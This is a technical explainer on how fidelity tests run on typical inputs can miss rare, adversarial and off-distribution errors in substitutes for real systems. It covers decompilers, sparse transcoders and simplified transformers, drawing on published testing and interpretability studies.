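# Replacement models tested only on typical inputs: what the fidelity scores leave unknown

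## What a fidelity test on sampled inputs can show

Engineers and researchers sometimes work with a substitute for a system that they cannot easily read. For example, a decompiler turns a compiled program's machine instructions back into source code that a person can follow. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, swap parts of a language model for simpler components and study those. The substitute has to behave like the original, or conclusions about one will not hold for the other. Fidelity is how closely their behavior matches on given inputs, and people usually measure it by running both systems on a sample of inputs and comparing the results.

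The sample is mostly ordinary material, such as web text for a language model. Safety researchers often care about other inputs, like disguised harmful requests or trigger phrases that set off a hidden behaviour.

### Differential testing

Compilation discards variable names, comments and most of the information about each variable's data type. A decompiler has to infer the types from the machine instructions, and a wrong inference can produce source code that reads well but computes something different from the original. An engineer usually has no original source to check the recovered code against, but can still run the original program. The engineer therefore compiles the recovered code, gives both programs the same inputs and looks for differences.

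This is differential testing, which McKeeman (1998) described in *Differential Testing for Software* after several years of testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A tester needs to know the right answer to judge a result, but for complex software nobody knows it in advance. If several compilers run the same test, one that disagrees with the others may have a bug. Nobody has to work out the answer by hand, so a machine can generate millions of tests. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe a form used at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. In decompiler testing, the original program is the standard, so a difference is normally treated as an error in the recovered code.

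The method's results depend heavily on the inputs. McKeeman wrote test programs at seven levels of quality. The crudest, strings of random characters, rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, which splits the text into words and symbols. Some tests began to compile and run at the fourth level, where every variable was declared and every expression had a valid type. At the seventh, he also made the tests resemble real programs so that developers, who had been dismissing odd test cases with "Nobody would do that", would take an interest in the results. McKeeman thought their objection had some merit, since a team with a long list of customer complaints has more important work than fixing exotic failures. But making tests resemble real programs also shifts them towards ordinary inputs.

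Dijkstra (1970) pointed out in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users need every one to be right because they don't know in advance which ones will come up. A tester can only sample, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. In another 1970 essay, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra complained of programmers who defend a failure as "a very, very special case".

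The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark has an exception when the possible inputs are few enough for a tester to try them all. A language model has far too many inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts.

### A length check that passes every ordinary test

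Suppose a program receives messages and the sender states the length of each one. The program stores the length as an unsigned 32-bit number, which can take any value from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and rejects anything too long:

`if (length > 100) reject();`

The decompiler recovers this line exactly, but declares `length` as a signed number. Signed 32-bit numbers use the same bit patterns to cover the range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so patterns from 2^31 upwards now represent negative values. The two programs agree on every length below 2^31. For example, both accept 50 and reject 101 and 1,000,000. At 4,294,967,295, the original rejects the message because the length is greater than 100, but the recovered program reads the same 32 bits as −1, which is not greater than 100, and accepts it. If a later step treats the number as unsigned again and copies `length` bytes into a small buffer,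 the copy runs far past the end of the buffer.

No ordinary user sends a message with a stated length of four billion, but an attacker may well, because extreme values are an obvious thing to try on a length field.

McKeeman's simplest measure of a test's completeness is statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the test has executed. In the example, two messages, of lengths 50 and 150, exercise both outcomes of the check and reach full statement coverage, and the programs agree on both. Input coverage, the share of possible inputs tested, is still close to zero. The programs disagree on exactly half of all possible lengths. A tester who drew lengths uniformly from the whole range would have an even chance of finding the error on each draw and would almost certainly find it within ten draws, but one who replayed a year of recorded messages would never find it. Whether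 the error is rare therefore depends on the test distribution, meaning the source of the test inputs and how often it yields each kind.

Dijkstra's own remedy was to examine the program's structure. If it shows that certain cases stand for all the others, a few tests and some reasoning can cover everything. That works here because, on common x86 processors, a compiler uses one jump instruction after an unsigned comparison and a different one after a signed comparison. An engineer can therefore tell which comparison the program makes by reading the machine code, without running it. A large neural network has no such instruction to look up, and most evidence about its replacement models still comes from sampled inputs.

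### Sparse substitutes for parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in sequence. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. Single neurons in an MLP tend to respond to many unrelated things, so describing the model neuron by neuron explains little.

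A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained component that rewrites activations as a few active features and then rebuilds the activations from those features. Many features turn out to match something a person can name, such as surnames or semicolons in citations. A transcoder has nearly the same design and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the transcoder as two steps:

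z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP, z(x) lists how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The full set of features, usually far larger than the number of activations, is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term penalises a wrong prediction and the second penalises feature activity, so that most features are inactive on any one token. For an SAE, the first term instead compares the output with the input activations. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate substitute. Training minimises the average of this sum over a large body of text, so an error on an input that hardly ever occurs there adds almost nothing to the training loss. The error will also barely change the score on a test that uses more text of the same sort.

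A replacement model is the original network with some of its parts swapped for sparse ones. Dunefsky and colleagues swapped one MLP at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs together with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention parts unchanged. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

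### Four ways to score fidelity

Normalised reconstruction error is the score closest to what training optimises. It is the squared difference between the original activations and the substitute's, averaged over many tokens and divided by the size or the variance of the original activations. A score of 0 means a perfect copy. When the error is divided by the variance, a score of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The score measures only error in the activations, and a small error there can affect the output a lot or not at all, depending on its direction.

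The rise in next-token loss measures how much the substitute worsens the model's predictions. The loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Dunefsky and colleagues ran each original model on 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, then ran it again with the substitute in place and compared the mean losses. As a worst case, they replaced the MLP's output with its average over the dataset, which removes whatever the MLP does for the particular token. The axes of their plots span roughly a tenth of a nat, while the losses lie between 3 and 4 nats. A rise of 0.03 nats can therefore look negligible beside the total loss and still be a substantial part of what the layer contributes.

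Another weakness of loss as a measure of fidelity is that it compares each model with the text, not with the other model. Suppose the next token is "cat". The original model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, while the substitute gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.01 and "bomb" 0.49. Both models have the same loss on this token, but the KL divergence between them is about 2 nats. KL divergence uses the full output distributions of the original, P, and the substitute, Q, and equals Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t. It is never negative and is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a large divergence at one position in the text cannot be offset by an improvement at another.

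The simplest score is top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. It doesn't account for lower-ranked tokens, and it depends a lot on the choice of prompts, because almost any substitute will complete a stock phrase correctly. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, to filter out "boring" tokens. That makes the test harder and more informative, but all the prompts still came from the same sort of text as the training data.

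### What a clean run bounds, and what an average hides

When a replacement model passes on all n independently drawn inputs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it with the warning that detecting no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

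A million clean tests bound the failure rate at about 3 in a million. That is a strong result for many purposes, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test. In the length example, a million recorded messages would all pass, and the bound would correctly put disagreements at fewer than 3 in a million messages of that kind, but an attacker who sends 4,294,967,295 causes a disagreement every time. Even within the test distribution, the failure rate for a small group of inputs may be higher than the overall bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, and testers can do the same with prompts.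 If 300 of the million test prompts asked for malware, the clean run bounds the failure rate on such prompts at 3/300, or 1%, more than three thousand times weaker than the overall bound.

Replacement models differ a little from the original on nearly every token, so researchers report averages, which can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose a replacement model adds 10 nats of loss on one token in a million. The probability it gives the correct token there falls by a factor of about 22,000, for instance from 0.9 to 0.00004, but the average loss rises by only 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats. The axis marks in Dunefsky and colleagues' plots are 0.01 or 0.02 nats apart, so this increase is a thousandth of the smallest step and would not show in any reported score. Failures of this size would have to occur on one token in a thousand to raise the average by 0.01 nats.

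A larger sample does not help, because it only estimates the same average more precisely. The 3.2 million tokens in that test would contain about three of the bad ones, and sorting the tokens by loss increase would probably put them at the top of the list, even though the average does not reveal them. This is one reason to report the worst cases, or to bound a high percentile of the error, alongside the average.

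### Rare, adversarial and off-distribution inputs

Rare inputs still come from the test distribution. An unusual surname or an obscure programming language, for example, will turn up in a large enough sample of web text. The rule of three therefore applies to such inputs, and the main danger is that an average score will hide how the replacement model does on them.

The frequency of adversarial inputs hardly matters, because somebody picks them for their effect. Sampling will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one input in 10^20, but an attacker who knows where to look or has a good way to search can still find it. The tester therefore has to search too, and even if a long search finds nothing, a better one might succeed.

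Off-distribution inputs are those that the test or training distribution rarely or never produces. They can arise without malicious intent. Researchers may apply a dictionary trained on web pages to chat conversations, or someone may run a decompiler on code from a compiler that its developers never tried. Even on ordinary text, a replacement model can receive such inputs internally. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder on activations from the original model, but when the replacement model runs, the later layers receive activations that the earlier substitutes have already distorted. The remedy is a test set from the new source, but testers can collect one only if they have thought of that source.

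The categories overlap. For example, the length of 4,294,967,295 belongs to all of them if the test distribution is ordinary traffic that includes a corrupted message once in several years. It is still useful to distinguish them because a result about one kind of input may leave questions about the others unanswered.

There is reason to expect some fidelity to carry over to other inputs, because typical inputs rule out many wrong substitutes. A decompiler that had written 10 for 100, or reversed the comparison, would have failed within a few ordinary messages. Ameisen and colleagues hope that broad training data will help, as will making the substitute match the original at every layer instead of only at the output. They also say that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a different function, with large errors elsewhere. The evidence on what happens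 in practice comes from one case in software and seven in neural networks, ranging from counts of decompiler bugs to an attempt at a statistical certificate for SAEs. For each, the question is how a substitute that scored well on typical inputs did on rare, adversarial or off-distribution ones.

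## Decompilers: which test programs and inputs exposed the errors

To test a decompiler, the tester picks programs to decompile, then picks inputs on which to run each original and its recovered copy. Program coverage is the range of code the decompiler has had to translate, and run-time coverage is the range of inputs on which the tester has compared the results. Testers missed the signed-length error because they lacked run-time coverage. But if no test program contains the construct that the decompiler gets wrong, such as a type of loop or a comparison, running the programs on more inputs won't reveal that mistake.

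### A comparison that goes wrong on every run

Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *D-Helix*, found an error of this sort in Ghidra, a decompiler that the US National Security Agency develops. The original program reads a character into a variable of type `char` and checks whether it is below 128:

`if (temp3 < 128)`

Ghidra's version of the line is

`if ((char)iVar1 < -0x80)`

where -0x80 is hexadecimal for −128. On most desktop computers a `char` is a signed 8-bit number between −128 and 127. The original condition is then true for every possible character and the recovered one is false for every possible character, so a single run that reaches this line would send the two programs down different branches. On ARM Linux, where a `char` is normally unsigned, they would disagree only on values from 0 to 127, but that still includes all plain English text.

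The error comes from several rewriting steps. Ghidra starts with the test 128 ≤ variable. One rule turns this into the equivalent 127 < variable. Because 127 fits into a signed 8-bit number, a second rule shrinks the constant from 32 bits to 8. Finally, a step meant to make the code more readable reverses the condition to variable < 128 but leaves the constant at 8 bits, where the bit pattern for 128 represents −128. Turning off either rule removes the error.

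Few programs trigger this bug, though any run of one that does would expose it. Zou and colleagues checked 36,628 functions from Ghidra and list only one that they repaired by turning off these rules. At that rate, a tester who decompiled 1,000 similar functions would have less than a 3% chance of finding the bug. Compilers also tend to delete comparisons that always give the same result, which makes the bug even rarer in compiled code.

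*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the run-time inputs matter instead. The function takes five signed integers, checks in turn whether each is greater than zero, and returns the position of the first that isn't. The decompiler in angr, an open-source tool for analysing programs, produces a neat version but declares all five numbers as unsigned. This is the signed-length mistake in reverse. A value such as −3 now passes the check, so only negative arguments reveal the error. The test inputs included some and caught it. Ghidra's version is much harder to read, but it gave the right answer on every test input.

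### Generated programs

Most campaigns have widened program coverage by generating test programs automatically. In an early campaign in 2020, Liu and Wang used a tool called DecFuzzer to find 1,423 inputs that triggered errors across four decompilers, and they identified 13 bugs in two of them. Each input is a whole test program, because that is what a decompiler takes in. Many of the inputs presumably triggered the same few bugs.

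DecFuzzer starts with random C programs and alters them in ways that should leave their output unchanged on a fixed set of run-time inputs. If the output changes after decompilation, the decompiler has probably made a mistake. Gorzynski and Donaldson explain in *FuzzFlesh* that DecFuzzer allows only one function besides the main one and leaves out arrays, pointers and structures (groups of variables stored together), because complicated code often fails to compile again after decompilation. Its programs look odd, but they lack features that almost every real C program uses.

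In *BIN2WRONG*, Yang and Nagy first sorted 64 previously reported errors in popular decompilers into wrong expressions, wrong control flow, wrong data (variables, types and values) and errors that appear only under particular compilation settings. They concluded that testers should vary the source code, the compiler, the optimisation settings and the compiled program's file format together. Their tool chooses from six compilers, 5,183 optimisation options and the file formats of Linux, Windows and macOS.

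It found 48 new errors in seven decompilers, and developers have confirmed 30 of them. In the same experiment, DecFuzzer found none and Cornucopia, which varies the optimisation settings of one compiler at a time, found ten. DecFuzzer's result may be due more to its age than to its method. When Gorzynski and Donaldson tried it with a recent version of Ghidra, none of its programs would recompile, and the tool can't detect a wrong translation without recompiling them.

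Most of the 48 errors don't need a particular combination of settings. By Yang and Nagy's counts, 44 appear without any optimisation flag and 41 appear in programs compiled with Clang, one of the most widely used C compilers. In one of the errors that do need particular settings, a loop in the source code counts up to 11. At the optimisation level -O1, the compiler replaced this with a count down to −11, and the commercial decompiler Binary Ninja recovered only the countdown, so the variable ended at −11. Another decompiler, Reko, turned a call `func(x, y, z)` into `func(z, y, x)` in Linux and macOS programs but not in Windows ones, which pass arguments in different registers.

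This approach has weak run-time coverage. Each generated program takes no outside input and does the same thing every time, so the tester gets one run per program and compares the final values of its variables. The tester will miss an error on a branch that this run doesn't take unless another generated program takes a similar branch.

FuzzFlesh, Gorzynski and Donaldson's tool, controls which branches a program takes. It draws a random graph of code blocks and the jumps between them, picks a random path through the graph, and builds a program that follows the path and records each block it visits. If the decompiled program visits different blocks, there is an error. In one case, the original program had a table of five jump destinations, but Ghidra produced a switch statement with only four cases, leaving out the one for 0. A test exposes an error like this only if it takes the missing case.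 FuzzFlesh tries only a set number of random paths, so it can generate a program that the decompiler gets wrong and still miss the error.

FuzzFlesh found 12 errors in four decompilers for C and Java. In six cases the decompiler translated a program incorrectly, and in the other six it rejected a program it should have been able to handle. FuzzFlesh's programs contain very little besides jumps, so the tool does not target arithmetic errors and would be unlikely to find the `char` bug. It did execute about 12,700 lines of Ghidra's decompiler that DecFuzzer's programs never reached. Another 39,800 of the decompiler's 71,600 lines were not executed by either tool.

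JD-Tester, which tests Java decompilers, found 62 bugs, but Gorzynski and Donaldson note that the vast majority were crashes or failures to produce any code. Users notice those immediately, whereas a wrong translation gives no warning, so the 62 bugs shouldn't be compared directly with the six wrong translations FuzzFlesh found.

### Comparing two functions on every input at once

Zou and colleagues' tool, also called D-Helix, covers more run-time behavior by letting symbols stand for a function's arguments instead of running the function on particular numbers. For both the original and the recovered function, it follows the possible paths through the code and builds a formula for the return value. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, then searches for arguments on which the two return values differ.

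For example, suppose one function returns 1 if a one-byte argument is 7 or 15, and 0 otherwise. A second function sets the bit worth 8 to zero, then returns 1 if the result is 7, and 0 otherwise. Since 7 and 15 differ only in that bit, the functions agree on all 256 possible bytes, and the solver can prove this without trying each one. The advantage is much larger with 32-bit arguments, which have over four billion possible values. Given the signed-length check, a solver would find a length of 2^31 or more without anyone having to think of testing one.

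The proof holds only within a simplified model of the program. D-Helix compares return values, so a function that returns the right number but writes the wrong data to memory can pass. If the analysis of a function takes longer than two minutes, the tool stops following any branch after two executions, so it may miss an error that appears on the tenth pass through a loop. It can't handle floating-point arithmetic, and it replaces the result of every call to another function with the sum of the lowest bytes of the arguments.

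Another weakness is that both sides of the comparison depend on the decompiler. Before producing C code, a decompiler translates the machine instructions into an intermediate form. D-Helix treats that form as the original, so it cannot detect mistakes in this first translation. It also relies on the decompiler for the number of arguments a called function has. If the decompiler has wrongly dropped an argument, that argument is missing from both formulas and they still match.

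Generated programs and symbolic comparison can each cover some of what the other misses. BIN2WRONG produces floating-point code, and it runs the original program, so it can catch errors in the first translation. D-Helix works on any program that the decompiler can process, so it can check real software without the source code. But the tester still has to supply a program containing the construct that the decompiler mishandles.

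### How often decompilers get ordinary code wrong

Zou and colleagues used 2,004 compiled files from well-known open-source projects, including curl, OpenSSL and the basic Linux commands. Ghidra and angr produced about 93,000 functions from these files, and D-Helix reported 4,515 of them, nearly 5%, as wrong. This seems like strong evidence that decompiler errors aren't limited to strange code.

The 5% average is misleading because the two decompilers have very different error rates. D-Helix found errors in 443 of the 36,628 functions it could check for Ghidra (1.2%) and in 4,071 of 15,877 for angr (26%). The 5% is also calculated over a total that includes about 40,000 functions D-Helix never compared, mostly because the recovered code wouldn't compile. Those functions are probably wrong more often than the ones it checked, since the most common reasons for failing to compile were mistakes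 in types and structures, which also cause wrong behaviour.

The 1.2% for Ghidra may also be too low because D-Helix can miss errors. Zou and colleagues examined 100 functions by hand for each decompiler and found some errors that the tool had missed. Even if they had found none, the rule of three would only put the miss rate below about 3%. For the roughly 36,200 Ghidra functions that passed, that would allow for almost 1,100 undetected errors, more than twice the 443 that D-Helix reported.

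For angr, the 26% partly reflects obvious failures. In a random sample of 500 wrong functions, 30% contained no code, only a name and a list of arguments. The others came from bugs in angr, such as missing support for a family of instructions that compilers very often use to store the result of a comparison. One error turned `return a < 26` into `return a`, which gives the same result only when `a` is 1.

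The files represent ordinary code reasonably well, and better than randomly generated programs would. They come from popular projects, and Zou and colleagues compiled them with the projects' default optimisation settings. But 1,715 of the 2,004 files, with nearly half of all the functions, belong to FFmpeg, a video and audio library. All the code is C for Linux, and the largest files are missing because they would have taken days to analyse. The sample also has no malware or built-in device software, which people often decompile. The results show that a decompiler can get a substantial share of everyday functions wrong, but the rates for Ghidra and angr differ too much to support a general figure.

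### Current decompilers

The tests above used older versions of the decompilers, and developers have since fixed many of the reported bugs. DeBench, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, is more recent. It has 240 small functions in eight files, each covering one topic, such as control flow or memory. Compiling each file with every combination of two compilers, five optimisation levels and four processor types, with and without debugging information, gives 640 programs. Five decompilers processed each program. Because their output rarely compiles unmodified, a language model then had up to 50 attempts to repair it.

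After repairs by the model GLM-4.7, 1,945 of the 3,200 recovered programs compiled. Only 24 of these, or 1.2%, printed exactly the same output as the original, and another 305 matched in part. The commercial decompiler IDA did best, with 15 exact matches out of 445, followed by Ghidra with 5 out of 470. Angr had 3 out of 306, and RetDec had none out of 339.

These numbers are very low partly because the test is strict. A file contains 30 functions on average, and one wrong line of output rules out an exact match. If every function independently had a 90% chance of being right, only about 4% of 30-function files would be entirely correct. Where Liu and colleagues could pair up function calls in the two programs, 78.5% had the same inputs and outputs. The language model may also have introduced errors during the repairs. The 1.2% is therefore a poor measure of how likely a single decompiled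 function is to be wrong, but it does show that successful compilation is weak evidence that the program behaves correctly.

Run-time coverage also limits these results. The test runs called at least 90% of the intended functions in every topic, but calling a function doesn't exercise all its branches, and an error on an unused branch goes undetected. Liu and colleagues plan to measure how much their tests miss by planting 2,400 known errors, such as a signed number changed to an unsigned one or a loop that runs once too often, and counting how many the tests catch. The count would help other testers judge how far to trust a passing result.

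### Whether the bugs cluster in rare constructs

A good score on typical programs would reassure people who work with such programs if decompiler errors occurred mostly in rare constructs. Whether they do depends a lot on whether one counts bugs or wrong functions. In Zou and colleagues' results for Ghidra, four bugs in recovering types and structures account for 352 of the 443 wrong functions, or almost 80%, while three bugs in recovering constants, including the one with 128, account for just 6. Many of the bugs are therefore obscure, but a wrong function most likely comes from one of a few common ones. DecFuzzer could not have found the structure bug because its test programs contained no structures.

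Yang and Nagy classify their 48 errors by source construct, compiler, optimisation setting and file format. Of these, 33 involve data, mostly the types and values of ordinary integers, decimal numbers and text. For example, three decompilers turned the number 1.0 into the very large integer with the same bit pattern. The error with the most serious consequences involved a switch statement in which one case changes the variable the switch tests. Binary Ninja rewrote the switch as a series of separate checks. After the case for 0 set the variable to 5, the decompiled program checked the variable again and also ran the code meant for values above 2. Programs that step through numbered states often contain switches like this. Binary Ninja's developers rated the bug as high severity and redesigned how the decompiler reconstructs control flow.

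FuzzFlesh, by Gorzynski and Donaldson, gives the best evidence that decompiler errors cluster. It groups most of the bugs it reports under loops, switch statements and loops with several entry points, which Java bytecode allows but Java source code can't express directly. One program with a loop of this last kind made the Java decompiler FernFlower fail, and removing any single block, jump or statement made the failure disappear. Ordinary test programs would be very unlikely to contain that exact arrangement.

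DeBench breaks its results down by topic, compiler, optimisation level and processor. The recovered programs did worst when the compiler hadn't optimised the code at all, so unusual compilation settings explain less than one might expect. Only 8.6% of the programs recovered from unoptimised code matched the original even in part. For the most aggressive setting, -O3, Liu and colleagues give 16.0% in one place and 24.8% in another, both well above 8.6%. They also report that every program in the C++ topic failed with all five decompilers. C++ accounts for only 12 of DeBench's 240 functions, although a great deal of commercial software uses it.

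None of these studies measures both how often each construct appears in ordinary software and how often decompilers get it wrong, and a proper test of the claim would need both. The way people find bugs also biases the evidence. Users report errors in common code, so developers tend to fix those first, while program generators search unusual code and find their bugs there. For Ghidra, the claim holds for many individual bugs but not for most of the functions it decompiled incorrectly. The claim is false for the version of angr that Zou and colleagues tested, because even a plain comparison in a return statement could come out wrong.

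## Simplified transformers that match in training and diverge on new inputs

When researchers train a small neural network on an artificial language, they know exactly what the training data contained, so they can deliberately choose unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They simplified each trained network, checked how well the simplified version matched the original on familiar inputs, and then compared the two on kinds of input that the training data had left out.

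### Predicting the next bracket

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and the pairs nest properly. For example, `([]{()})` belongs to the language, but `([)]` doesn't, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. After `([]{()`, the only valid closing bracket is `}`. To predict it, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

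A transformer can do this in two steps. It first computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `([]{()})` the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. It then finds the latest opening bracket that raised the depth to its current value. After `([]{()` the depth is 2, and that bracket is `{`.

Friedman and colleagues sorted their test strings by structure, the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. The most familiar test set used structures that also occurred in training. The held-out sets used new structures, either at different lengths or with deeper nesting than any training string. A network that uses the two-step method should handle new structures, since the method works for any pattern. Deeper nesting is harder because the network has to represent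 depths that did not occur in training.

### Simplifying the attention

Attention determines how much each position draws on every earlier one. The network computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier position, and the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query get the most attention. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors and left the rest of the network unchanged.

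Their first method was singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions. It takes a matrix X, whose rows are vectors that the network produced on sample data, and writes it as

X = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions, ordered by how much of the data's total squared size lies along each. Keeping only the first r columns, V_r, replaces each vector x with V_r V_rᵀ x, which removes its components along the other directions. If r is 2 or 3, a researcher can plot the result and look for patterns.

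The second method, k-means clustering, sorts the vectors into a fixed number of groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group. A third simplification, one-hot attention, gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

Friedman and colleagues compared a simplified network with the original by measuring how closely their attention patterns matched and how often they predicted the same bracket (top-token agreement).

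### Results on the bracket strings

With only four dimensions left, agreement on familiar structures was nearly 100%, but Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified networks were consistently less faithful on held-out strings. Somebody who tested only on familiar structures would miss this gap and reasonably conclude that the four dimensions contain everything the attention needs. The paper shows agreement on the separate held-out sets as curves, without a single figure for each.

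The simplified version sometimes failed on new structures or greater depths that the original handled, and sometimes did better than the original. In the second case, a researcher who studied the simplified version would expect the original to succeed on inputs where it fails.

On the deeper strings, the original's accuracy was only about 75%, which limits how well accuracy can measure fidelity. If the original gets 75 of 100 predictions right, a simplified version that gets all 100 right would disagree with it on 25. A version that also gets 75 right could miss a different 25, and then the two would disagree on 50 despite having the same accuracy. Next-token loss has the same weakness.

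### Why the discarded part matters later

SVD discards the directions that contribute least to the vectors on the sample data. A direction may contribute little because the network hardly uses it, or because the inputs that depend on it are rare in the sample.

For example, suppose one direction has a value of 3 at one training position in a thousand, where the nesting is unusually deep, and 0 everywhere else. Its average squared size is 9/1000, or 0.009. If the average squared sizes of the other directions add up to 10, dropping this one loses less than 0.1% of the total. Now suppose half the positions in a new test set are that deep and the other directions still add up to 10. The average squared size along the first direction rises to 4.5, and dropping the same direction now loses about 31% of the total.

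Clustering can fail in a similar way. If the training strings never went beyond depth 10, every group average comes from depths 1 to 10. Vectors for depths 11 and 12 may then end up in the group for depth 10. The network could no longer distinguish these three depths when matching brackets, even if the original vectors did.

Friedman and colleagues report that the gap appears even with simplifications that don't depend on sample data, such as one-hot attention, which needs only the attention scores for the current input. One possible reason is that attention on familiar strings is already concentrated on one position, so moving the remaining few percent there changes almost nothing. On a longer or deeper string, the original network might spread its attention over several brackets, and giving it all to the highest-scoring one would change the result a lot. If that bracket were the correct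 one, the simplified network would do better than the original.

### Completing computer code

In the second task, the networks learned to predict the next character of real Java code, and the held-out tests included other programming languages. Agreement between the simplified and original networks varied with what they had to predict. On words that had appeared earlier in the code, such as a variable's name, they agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on unseen languages.

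The simplified model could plausibly diverge from the original on repeated words. To copy a name, the network has to find where the name occurred before, using the same keys and queries that the simplification alters. A new language also surrounds the names with different punctuation and keywords.

Friedman and colleagues found no such gap for Java code with deeper nesting, although greater depth had caused errors in the bracket task. Ordinary Java may already contain enough variety in depth, or few characters may depend on depth at all. A change that causes errors in one task may be harmless in another, so researchers would need to test it in each.

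A careful tester would be less surprised by the code result than by the bracket result, where the near-perfect score on familiar inputs gave no warning. In the code experiment, the 75% agreement on repeated words is a warning even before anyone tries another language, although a tester who looked only at the average over all characters would miss it if the other characters were easier.

### An earlier form of the problem in BERT

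Researchers had met a related problem before they tested simplified networks in this way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A common way to find out what a neuron represents is to run many sentences through the model and look for something shared by those that activate the neuron most.

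Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Each list alone suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

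Neuron 221 was fairly typical. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. They also found patterns in 82% of the lists for random directions, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions. A convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has that meaning.

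This is partly because each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects also have similar activations, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction often come from the same small region of activation space and share a topic. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns.

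Some meanings persisted when the dataset changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9%, still far more than chance would produce. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that each promote one particular next token, because such neurons should behave more consistently across contexts. Its example prompts also come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

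Friedman and colleagues tested simplified networks, which can run in place of the original model, unlike the neuron descriptions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested. Friedman's team could therefore compare the networks' outputs directly with the model's. The outputs matched almost perfectly on familiar bracket strings, but not as closely on unfamiliar ones.

### Larger models and other simplifications

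Friedman and colleagues tested small networks on mostly synthetic data and did not use sparse dictionaries to simplify them. A large dictionary has room for a feature that only rare inputs need, unlike SVD with a few directions, although training does little to ensure that the dictionary learns such a feature well. The bracket results therefore don't establish how sparse dictionaries behave on new data.

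Nobody appears to have repeated the SVD and clustering experiment on a large language model in 2025 or 2026. Related tests with other kinds of simplification have had mixed results.

*The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports on pruning, which removes parts of a pretrained language model and leaves a smaller subnetwork. Pruning with different random seeds could produce subnetworks that performed about as well as the original on familiar data but generalised differently from each other. The sparser ones generalised worse. All the subnetworks shared a set of attention heads that compute shallow features, and the full model generalises through additional heads that interact with these. Pruning can apparently remove some of the additional heads without much effect on the score on familiar data, much as SVD can drop a direction that the sample data rarely use.

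Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They turned small transformers into short programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the steps of a transformer. One program covers a Dyck language with a single bracket type and a maximum depth of four. It computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers seen so far. Every string has exactly one start marker, so comparing the proportions gives the depth. The program then applies a rule that works for strings of any length: it allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

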